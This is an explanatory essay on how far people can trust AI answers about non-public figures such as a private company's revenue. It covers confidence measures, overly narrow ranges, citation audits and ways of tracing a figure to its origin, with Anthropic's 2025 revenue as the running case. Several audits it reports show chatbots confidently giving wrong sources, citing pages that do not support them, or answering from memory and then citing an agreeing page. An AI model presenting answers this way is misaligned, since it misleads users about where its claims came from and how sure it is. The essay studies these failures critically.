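Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.790 on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics. P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, scored 0.698. A detector trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687, and did worse when the questions differed from its training examples. Semantic entropy doesn't need such examples, which is an advantage for questions about private companies. These comparisons used Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with up to 70 billion parameters, all of which are long out of date.

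In one of the study's examples, a model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question as uncertain. Revenue figures could cause the same problem, since $58 million and $60 million contradict each other if taken literally, although most users would see them as agreeing. Anyone applying the method to company figures would have to choose a tolerance, such as 10%, within which two figures count as the same answer.

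The method can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say so themselves, and give errors learned from training data as an example. We can see why by asking how much agreement should change a user's mind:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement if right) / P(agreement if wrong)

Suppose a user thinks a model's figure is as likely to be right as wrong, and asks the model again. If the model usually repeats figures it has learned correctly but varies its guesses, it might repeat a right figure 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. Getting the same figure again then raises the chance that it is right from 50% to 90%. But if many websites have copied a rumour that a furniture maker earns $60 million, the model might repeat that figure 90% of the time whether it is true or false. Getting it again then leaves the chance at 50%.

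Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined estimation questions, and most of its models together gave about 185,000 answers to the same 529 questions. As its title indicates, errors that models share on a question limit how much combining their answers can help.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A range can express the uncertainty in an estimate better than a percentage can. The supplier trying to find out whether a customer earns $20 million or $60 million needs to know how often a model's ranges contain the true figure. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough size that people can work out from general knowledge, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers were powers of ten, so a model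 had to get only the order of magnitude right.

Across three small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so only about 65% of the time on average. The researchers also built ranges from the token probabilities of one of these models, GPT-4o mini.

| Intended coverage | Ranges the model stated | Ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
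| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

GPT-4o mini's stated ranges contained the truth about equally often whatever confidence level the researchers asked for, so a user would have gained almost nothing by asking for 99% instead of 90%. Ranges derived from token probabilities contained the truth more often, but their extra width gave them a worse interval score at the 90% level, since that score penalises width as well as misses.

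Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model acts as if it sees only some of the possibilities its evidence allows, and a different set each time. This is an assumption, though it would explain why coverage levels off. If it is right, one remedy is to ask for a range many times, then combine one of the lowest lower limits with one of the highest upper limits.

The correction that worked best was conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to calculate how much wider the ranges need to be. For each question, the researchers measured how far the truth fell outside the model's range, counting it as negative if the truth was inside. They then sorted these distances and widened every new range, at both ends, by the one in position

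k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

where n is the number of questions and α is the acceptable share of misses.

Suppose we have a model's ranges for 19 companies with published revenue and want 90% coverage. Then k is 18, so we use the 18th smallest distance. FermiEval, the researchers' benchmark, measures distance in powers of ten, so we widen a range by dividing its lower limit and multiplying its upper limit by the same factor. If the 18th distance is a factor of 1.5, a new range of $40 million to $60 million becomes about $27 million to $90 million.

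After this correction, all three models had close to the intended coverage. Their interval scores also improved by 25% on average at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level, so the gain in coverage was worth the added width.

The method guarantees coverage only if the new questions are similar to those used for the correction. A developer would probably have to base the correction on listed companies, and tests show that models are more accurate for the larger and better-known of these. The correction could therefore be too small for an obscure private company. The guarantee also applies to the average over many questions, so a particular range may be much less reliable.

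Widening a range also does little to correct for a false report. In summer 2026, a model that relied on the $10 billion figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue might have given a range of $9 billion to $11 billion. Widening this by a factor of 1.5 at each end gives $6 billion to $16.5 billion, which still excludes the $4.6 billion in the leaked prospectus.

### How readers judge a model's confidence

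Even an accurate signal of confidence is useful only if people can read it. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Much like chatbot users, participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probabilities.

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance, so the explanations left out useful information that the probabilities contained. On multiple-choice questions, these participants also overestimated how often the models were right.

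In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted "I am sure" more than "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. They also trusted longer explanations more, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In Mason and Anand's tests, fabricated answers tended to be longer than factual ones. The two studies used different models and questions, but together they suggest that people can trust an answer more because it is long and detailed, when that is a reason to check it.

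Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matched its wording to the model's internal probability. They kept only the judgements from the second experiment where the explanation sounded unsure and the probability was low, or the explanation sounded sure and the probability was high. These judgements were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. So developers could help users by matching a model's wording to its internal signals, provided those signals are informative for the kind of question being asked.

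The participants could do little to correct the models' answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they followed the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Someone asking about a private company's revenue is usually no better able to correct the model.

### Confidence in a report and confidence in a fact

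When a figure isn't public, it's often unclear what a model's confidence refers to. If a reply gives Morgan Stanley's estimate of Rolex's sales and adds "95% confident", the user can't tell whether that is confidence that the bank published the estimate or that the estimate is accurate.

A better reply would address the two claims separately. The user can check the first by finding the estimate. The bank's record with Swatch Group's brands is better evidence about the second than the model's confidence is.

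Disagreement between repeated answers is more dependable evidence that a model doesn't know a fact than agreement is that it does. If ten answers about a company range from $20 million to $200 million, the model has no stable figure, and the user should not rely on any one of them. Ten matching answers are good evidence that the figure is right only when wrong answers would probably have differed from one another, as they might for an obscure figure that the company published once.

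## Whether citations make an answer trustworthy

Chatbots with a search tool usually attach links to their answers. Unlike stated confidence or repeated questions, a link gives users a page outside the model to check the answer against. For a private company's revenue, the link helps only if the user opens it, the page supports the chatbot's claim, and whoever wrote the page had some way of knowing the figure.

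### How a model produces a cited answer

Suppose someone asks a search-equipped chatbot for a private furniture maker's revenue. The system turns the question into one or more search queries, downloads some of the resulting pages, numbers them, and puts their text into the model's input along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer, predicting the reference numbers just as it predicts words, and the interface turns each number into a link. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially this process for AI search engines and for "deep research" products, which run many searches and write a long report.

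Other systems write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such links can't show where the answer came from, because the answer existed before the system found the pages. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from fetched documents.)

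The process can go wrong at every step. The search may return only directory sites and miss an interview in which the owner declined to discuss revenue. The model may misread a page and report the parent company's revenue. It may write "$60 million" from memory and cite a page that only mentions the company. Or it may accurately report a figure that was itself a guess. A user who opens the link can spot a misreading or an irrelevant page, but won't find the interview that the search missed and may not be able to tell that the figure is a guess.

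### When a page supports a sentence

Many researchers who audit citations decide what counts as support using a standard called "attributable to identified sources". Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google developed it in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A judge puts "According to the cited pages" in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the sentence is true.

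Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, built two measures on this standard:

citation recall = fully supported sentences / sentences about the outside world

citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

A page that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if no single citation supports the whole sentence but the sentence's citations together do. The table applies the rules to an invented four-sentence answer about the furniture maker.

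| Sentence | Pages cited | Content of the pages | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company began in 1987 and is based in Ohio. | A, B | A gives the year, B the state | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It employs about 400 people. | C | The company's own figure of 400 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Its revenue last year was $60 million. | D, E | D gives $60 million, E describes a new showroom | Yes | 1 of 2 |
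| It makes a profit. | None | | No | None |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the five citations count, so precision is 80%. Researchers need both measures because either is easy to raise alone. A system that cited every page it found after every sentence would have high recall but low precision. It could get perfect precision by citing sources only for its safest sentence, but then its recall would be low. Neither measure depends on the basis for the $60 million figure on page D.

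### Audits of search engines and news answers

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. They gave each engine 1,450 questions, including old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and had 34 people judge the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11% for YouChat to 69% for Perplexity, and precision from 64% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

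People rated YouChat's answers the most helpful, even though its citations were the least precise, and rated Bing Chat's the least helpful. Across the engines, the correlation between precision and helpfulness was −0.96, but this comes from only four averages, and the helpfulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. The researchers suggest that Bing Chat often copied sentences from its sources, which made the sentences easy to support but not always relevant.

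In the same study, recall was 63% for questions with a short answer in Wikipedia but only 44% for essay questions, which usually have no ready-made answer online. The researchers suspect that engines write unsupported sentences when the search finds nothing that answers the question. A search for a secretive company's revenue usually finds nothing reliable.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises the results of SourceCheckup, an automated check of citations in medical answers that Wu and colleagues published in 2025. Between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources, and even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The share is higher for responses than for statements because a single unsupported statement means the response is not fully supported. If each statement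 had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested whether chatbots could find the source of a text. In February 2025, researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT named the wrong article 134 times out of 200, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages.

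Few people use chatbots this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. The results show how badly these tools identified sources in early 2025, but not how often an ordinary cited answer was wrong.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied more typical questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a sourcing problem in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If the journalists judged the same number of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35%.

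The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the EBU warns against directly comparing that study with the results from all 22 organisations. The EBU does not seem to have repeated the test in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still used the 2025 figures.

For another 2026 test, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and the chatbots did not consistently attribute claims to sources. A chatbot that has a search tool may still answer from memory. Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a test by Wired in which some chatbots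 gave very inaccurate answers about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and one denied that it had happened.

### Audits of deep-research systems

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked nine AI search and deep-research products 303 questions. About half were leading questions on debated topics, and experts contributed the rest. The table shows the results for five deep-research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary search.

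| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The large gap between GPT-5's two modes suggests that the way a product searches and cites matters as much as the model behind it. But the exact numbers may be unreliable, because a language model did the judging and its verdicts correlated only 0.62 with people's. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in one place and 50.3% in another.

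Perplexity's figures are hard to reconcile. An average report contained about 30 statements, seven of them relevant, and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six in total. If 58% of those citations were accurate, each report had three or four accurate citations. Yet 97.5% of relevant statements had no support, so nearly all of the accurate citations would have to belong to irrelevant statements. The 97.5% may therefore partly reflect a fault in the scoring.

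Scores are higher on other benchmarks. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks based on Perplexity users' requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

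Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step at which errors enter deep-research systems. In these systems, some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and a main agent assembles the report, so information can be distorted as it passes from one agent to the next. The researchers sampled sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and compared them with what that agent had received.

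Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. These mistakes include missing or incomplete citations as well as false statements. In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the main agent. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information and giving it excerpts from the pages instead of another agent's notes raised citation recall by 5%. The study used only 20 tasks, and its automatic judge matched people's verdicts 76% of the time. Still, the results give users a reason to be more careful with a revenue figure that a system pieced together from several pages than with one it took from a single page.

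A claim can have evidence behind it even when its citation is missing or weak. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached quotations that fully supported only 37.1% of its claims, but the material it had read contained support for 85.1%. For three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, the material each had read contained support for more than 92.5% of its claims.

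It is hard to tell how much citations have improved, because hardly anyone repeats an audit with the same questions and rules. The best scores for supported statements rose from 69% in 2023 to 87.5% in 2025 and more than 92.5% in 2026, but the later audits were more lenient. They accepted support from any source the system had listed or read, while the 2023 audit required the page cited for a sentence to support it. The best precision scores are much closer together, at 89.5% for Bing Chat in 2023 and 94% for Claude on DeepResearch Bench.

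### Support and cause

Even when a page supports a sentence, the model may not have got the sentence from that page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "correct" if the page supports the statement, and "faithful" if the page also influenced the model to make it. They use "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then picks a page that fits. In their example, a model has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that agrees.

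In one paper, researchers had Cohere's Command R+, a model built for cited answers, answer real Google questions. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a page, typically two to four tokens long, and added them to the end of other pages, where the phrases had no context and proved nothing. When the model answered again, it cited 12% of the altered pages that were originally random and 57% of those it had earlier judged relevant but left uncited. The 57% is the share of pages in this second group that the model cited, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of citations.

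The experiment shows that the model often cited pages because they contained matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. The model could have learned the fact from a genuine page and then cited the doctored one too.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models answer from memory. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved pages, replaced it with a false one throughout the pages, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the pages if it gave the false value and on memory if it repeated the original. Across six small open-weight models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory.

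The rate of answers from memory depended on how implausible the false year was. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it changed by more than a century. A model that rejects an absurd date may be behaving sensibly, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use. In about a quarter of its answers, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date but said the source seemed wrong. The researchers didn't count these as answers from memory.

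Readers could not tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the pages or from the model's memory. In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the pages. Automatic support checkers also failed to distinguish the two kinds of claim. When Qwen2.5-7B cited a page for a claim from memory, the page never contained the year in the answer, because the researchers had removed it. Yet a common checker gave these claims higher average support scores than claims taken from the pages. A person who opened the page would have seen at once that the year was missing.

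In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) found a possible reason why models cite pages that don't support their answers. They ran one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same question with a relevant page and with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. That tendency depended a lot on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared on the page. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. A model that works this way might cite a page about the right furniture maker for a figure that isn't on it.

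Whether a model took its answer from the cited page or from its training matters when the evidence changes. In September 2026, a model that had learned the $10 billion figure for Anthropic's 2025 revenue might have retrieved an article about the leaked prospectus, which gave $4.6 billion, and still have answered "$10 billion" with a link to the article. The source also matters when the page supports the answer, though the user may not care, because the link can look like independent confirmation of what the model learned in training even if the page and the training text both copied the same rumour.

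### What citations do to readers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Among those shown citations, some got the top Google results for the text of the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

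The researchers report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, and five links raised it no more than one. Participants checked the links in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. When they checked a random link, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So random citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't check them.

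"Checking" here meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address, which is less than opening the page. But participants were paid two dollars to ask whatever they liked, and someone about to ship $200,000 of goods on credit would have more reason to check. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. That is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the 9.8%, which is a share of answers. In the experiment, 42% of participants who saw citations checked at least one.

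In the 2023 audit, a quarter of citations didn't support their sentences. If readers check one answer in ten without knowing which citations are bad, they will miss about nine in ten of the bad ones. The name of the source may make this worse. A survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) found that people's trust in AI answers depends on the news brands they cite. Your AI Reference attributed its incorrect $10 billion figure to CNBC, so a chatbot that repeated the attribution would have given the figure the credibility of CNBC's name.

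### Perfect citations to a guess

Even if every link worked, every page supported its sentence and every reader opened it, an answer about a non-public fact could still be wrong, because the page might contain only a guess. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures concern whether readers can check a statement, not whether it is true.

Swatch Group's letter to Morgan Stanley shows how inaccurate a well-cited answer can be. Suppose a model gives the sales of twelve of the group's brands and cites the bank's estimate for each. Its citation recall and precision are both 100%, but by Swatch Group's account, half of those figures are off by more than 20%. Better citations would not help, because the errors are in the bank's estimates.

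Citations are still useful when the cited page explains where its figure came from. A reader who follows a link to a bank's estimate can treat the figure as an estimate, which a reader given only the number can't do. A citation is much less useful when it leads to a directory site that prints "Revenue: $60 million" with no explanation, because the reader learns only that someone published the number.

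An AI may have written the cited page. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, who found that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search engines were AI-generated. A model could therefore guess a company's revenue, a website could publish the guess, and another model could cite the website. In this kind of circular reporting, the citation would get a perfect score even though the figure began as a guess.

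Under the attribution standard, the judge also evaluates a different claim from the one the user reads. The judge adds "According to the cited pages" to the sentence to decide whether the citation is good, but the user sees the sentence without those words, as a plain claim about the company.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Audits have mostly measured the first two. The table shows which problems precision and recall would reveal and what else could reveal them.

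| Problem | Do precision and recall reveal it? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| The link leads nowhere | Yes, if the judge opens it | Open every link |
| The page doesn't contain the figure | Yes | Compare the page with the sentence |
| The model answered from memory and cited a page that agrees | No | Change the figure on the page and ask again |
| The search missed a better source | No | Have a person search independently |
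| The page contains a guess | No | Find the figure's origin and check whether the answer calls it an estimate |
| The page gives a figure from an insider, but it is wrong | No | Wait for the company's accounts |

A later-disclosure test could measure whether citations say anything about accuracy when the facts aren't public. Examiners would also record which of the saved answers had a citation that supported the figure. Once the companies had published, they could calculate

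value of a citation = share right among supported answers − share right among the rest

Suppose that 60 of 100 revenue figures have a supporting citation, and that 24 of those 60 (40%) and 8 of the other 40 (20%) are right. Accuracy is then 20 percentage points higher for figures with a supporting citation. Part of that difference could arise because models are more accurate about well-known companies, which also appear on more websites. Examiners would therefore have to compare companies of similar size and press coverage. If the difference then fell to zero, users could still use a supporting citation to find where the number was published, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the number was right.

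## How to trace and report a non-public figure

When a cited page gives a company's revenue, the reader still has to trace the figure back to someone who could have known it and check what it originally measured.

### The steps

1. Ask who could know the fact. For a private company's revenue, that is mainly its finance staff, auditors, lenders and large investors. If a page doesn't connect its figure to any of them, even through a reporter, the figure is probably an estimate.
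2. Find the first publication. Search for the number together with the company's name, and follow every "per" and "according to" back to the page it refers to.
3. Open that page and read the sentence that contains the number. Headlines and copies often drop a qualifying word.
4. Count independent origins, not pages.
5. Check the measure, the period and the date. "Revenue" may be a run rate, "last year" may be a financial year, and a page may describe a document that nobody outside the company could read yet.
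6. Grade the origin and the claim separately.
7. Report the figure with its source, measure and date, and give a range if the evidence supports one. If the trail doesn't lead to anyone who could know, say that the figure is not public.

A model with search can follow the same steps, but it should tell the user when it has found only a copy of the figure. For example, a model that hasn't opened CNBC's article can honestly write "according to Your AI Reference, which credits CNBC," but not "according to CNBC."

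The fifth step matters even when the source is good. Patience (2026) explains in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer spends $1 through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI records only its share, about 20 cents. Accounting rules permit both methods, so comparing the two companies' revenue can mislead even when both figures are accurate.

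### Many pages, one origin

Circular reporting makes a single claim look independently confirmed. Suppose a directory site guesses that a furniture maker earns $60 million a year, and a trade newsletter copies the number. The directory later cites the newsletter as its source. A reader now finds two pages that support each other, although both rely on the original guess.

More often, other outlets repeat the original report. In January 2026, a Reuters story, *Anthropic hikes 2026 revenue forecast 20%, The Information reports* (Dey, 2026), repeated The Information's report that Anthropic expected sales to quadruple that year to as much as $18 billion. That implies about $4.5 billion for 2025. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report, so its story added no evidence beyond The Information's article.

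The $10 billion figure for the same year appeared more widely. Quartz (2026) reported on June 1 that Anthropic had "posted" $10 billion in annual revenue the year before. Your AI Reference published the figure two days later and credited CNBC, while another page on the same site gave it without credit. Both sites compared this "annual revenue" with a run rate of $47 billion. The similar wording suggests a shared origin, although independent reporters could each have mistakenly compared the two different measures.

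Although The Information's figure had only one known origin, it was close to the $4.6 billion that Anthropic later filed. Counting a number's origins shows how much evidence there is for it, but a single well-placed source can be right even when a dozen pages disagree with it.

Sources can also be only partly independent. If two reporters each speak to a different investor who saw the same company presentation, they have two sources for what was in the presentation but only one, the company, for whether its numbers were right.

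### Grading the source and the claim

Intelligence services have long used the Admiralty code, or NATO system, which gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

| Source | Reliability | Claim | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
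| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An F is not worse than an E. It is the right grade for an unknown website with no record to judge.

The source and the claim get separate grades because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular claim is true. A reader might give Quartz a B but its $10 billion claim a 5, because the claim conflicts with Anthropic's statements. An anonymous blog that reported Anthropic's confidential filing in June would get an F, but its claim would get a 1 because the company had announced the filing itself.

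The scheme offers little protection against circular reporting unless graders first trace the copies back to their source. Someone who counts the pages repeating the $10 billion figure as separate sources would give the claim a 1.

For company finances, the kind of origin is a useful guide to the first grade. The table ranks six kinds, starting with the strongest.

| Origin | What it can establish | Main weakness |
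|---|---|---|
| Audited accounts in a public filing | What the company earned under accounting rules | They arrive late and may not cover the latest months |
| Company statement | That the company stands behind the number | The company chooses the measure |
| Leaked document | The figures in a document that insiders used | Outsiders may not know whether it is genuine, complete or final |
| Anonymous source | That someone a reporter trusted gave the number | Readers can't judge the person's access or motive |
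| Estimate from a financial model | A plausible range, if the inputs are public | One bad input can distort the whole result |
| Unsourced page | That somebody published the number | It gives the reader nothing to check |

The order is only a starting point. For example, leaked audited accounts are better evidence of a year's revenue than a company's statement about its run rate.

Willison (2026) defended Anthropic's run-rate figures against readers who distrusted them because they came from the company. Anthropic had published them in funding announcements, and lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. This is a good reason to believe that the company didn't invent the numbers, but it doesn't show that the run rate is the most informative measure.

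In Anthropic's case, leaked revenue figures closely matched the prospectus. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported revenue of $4.73 billion in the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion in the second, based on documents that Bloomberg had seen. According to Sacra, the prospectus gave $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion.

Anonymous sources are harder to grade, but Willison (2023) points out in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* that journalists use conventions that hint at how they got their information. "Documents seen by Bloomberg" is more informative than "people familiar with the matter", because a document records the exact figure, which a person may misremember.

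An estimate can appear without a label even on the estimator's own page. Sacra's profile of Anthropic lists "Revenue" of $80 billion for 2026 at the top, and the text below explains that this is Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue at the end of October. Anthropic's filed revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, so a model that used only the top of the page would greatly overstate what the company had earned.

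### Where the $10 billion came from

A reader tracing the $10 billion figure in June 2026 would have learned from an article published the previous week that it was an annualized run rate. On May 29, Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic's annualized run rate had risen to $47 billion from $10 billion at the end of 2025. A Fortune profile in December had predicted a run rate of "close to $10 billion" by the end of the year. Anthropic's own figure, which Willison quotes from an April announcement, was approximately $9 billion.

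In a February interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that revenue went from zero to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He didn't call these figures run rates, but they fit run rates much better than yearly totals. Patience gives a run rate of $87 million for January 2024, close to Amodei's $100 million, whereas Lorica puts revenue for all of 2023 at only $41 million.

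It is unclear who first turned the run rate into "annual revenue". Quartz gave no source, so the error may have started in the interview, in the CNBC article that Your AI Reference credited, or when an editor shortened a sentence. The same thing happened to another figure in March. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported a run rate above $19 billion. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Posts $19B in Revenue as Talks With the Pentagon Resume* used the word "annualized" in its text but not in its headline.

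The definition of the run rate shows why the difference is so large. A quotation that Willison (2026) posted from Reuters Breakingviews, which relied on one anonymous person, describes the calculation:

run rate = 13 × usage sales in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

Suppose a company sells $600 million of usage in 28 days and $100 million of subscriptions in a month. Its annual run rate is 13 × $600 million plus 12 × $100 million, or $9 billion, even if it sold almost nothing in the rest of the year.

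A reader could reject the $10 billion figure without a filing, because it was higher than even Anthropic's run rate at the end of a year of rapid growth.

A reader could also have estimated the actual revenue. Patience gives a run rate of $1 billion for December 2024, and Fortune (2026) gives $4 billion for July 2025. If we treat the July figure as the midpoint of the year and assume that the run rate rose in a straight line between these points, revenue in billions of dollars was

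first half: ½ × (1 + 4)/2 = 1.25

second half: ½ × (4 + 9)/2 = 3.25

The total is $4.5 billion, or about $4.2 billion if growth is a constant percentage within each half. The prospectus later gave $4.6 billion. Nolan reported $1.2 billion for the first half, which leaves $3.4 billion for the second.

On May 28, the day before the article with the correct label, Fortune (2026) gave "a reported $7 billion in calendar 2025". This may also have been a run rate without its label, since the run rate would have been about $7 billion in the autumn.

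*Anthropic's Revenue Discrepancy*, by jorisw, summarises an article by Zitron about a sworn statement filed in court on March 9. In the statement, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, put the company's total revenue to date at more than $5 billion. Zitron contrasted this with the $19 billion that Anthropic had claimed publicly. But the $19 billion was a run rate, not a total since the company's founding, so both figures could be true. "More than $5 billion" doesn't rule out $10 billion for 2025 alone, although it would have been a strange way to describe a total that large.

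### A filing that outsiders could not read

Sometimes the date is enough to expose a false source. In *Anthropic's IPO Unpacked*, Cung told software developers what Anthropic's prospectus contained. Cung wrote that the filing "shows" more than 10 million weekly users and over 1,000 enterprise customers, and that it has a useful section on risks. The post says the filing happened "last week", and a chart caption mentions June 2026.

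Anthropic sent its draft prospectus to the regulator confidentially on June 1. Three days later, Augment described the filing as sealed and said it had reconstructed its own article from public information. AllMind searched the regulator's database on September 6 and found no prospectus from Anthropic since the start of August. The public version came out on October 26, more than four months after Augment's article.

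Cung could have seen a leaked copy, but the post doesn't mention one and its figures make this unlikely. It says Anthropic was seeking a valuation of more than $60 billion, although Anthropic (2026) had announced a valuation of $965 billion on May 28. The lower number is close to the $61.5 billion valuation that AllMind lists for a March 2025 funding round. Anthropic had also said on June 1 that it had not set a share price, and the public filing in October still left the price blank.

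The numbers seem to have come from an earlier post by Cung, *Anthropic Just Filed to Go Public*, which gave the same user, customer and valuation figures without a source and correctly described the filing as confidential. About a week later, Cung presented those figures as the filing's contents.

One of the claims was accurate. Cung wrote that a few large customers brought in a significant share of revenue, and Nolan later reported from the real prospectus that the top five accounted for about 25%. But many companies that sell to businesses depend on a few large customers, so this could easily have been a good guess.

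A model that retrieved the June post could have written "Anthropic's S-1 shows over 1,000 enterprise customers" and cited a page that fully supported the sentence. To catch the error, it would have had to compare the post's date with the date the prospectus became public.

### Three replies to one question

Suppose a user asked a model in mid-June 2026 how much revenue Anthropic made in 2025.

A poor reply would be "Anthropic made $10 billion in revenue in 2025, according to CNBC." This presents a run rate as the year's revenue, and CNBC is the wrong attribution if the model opened only Your AI Reference.

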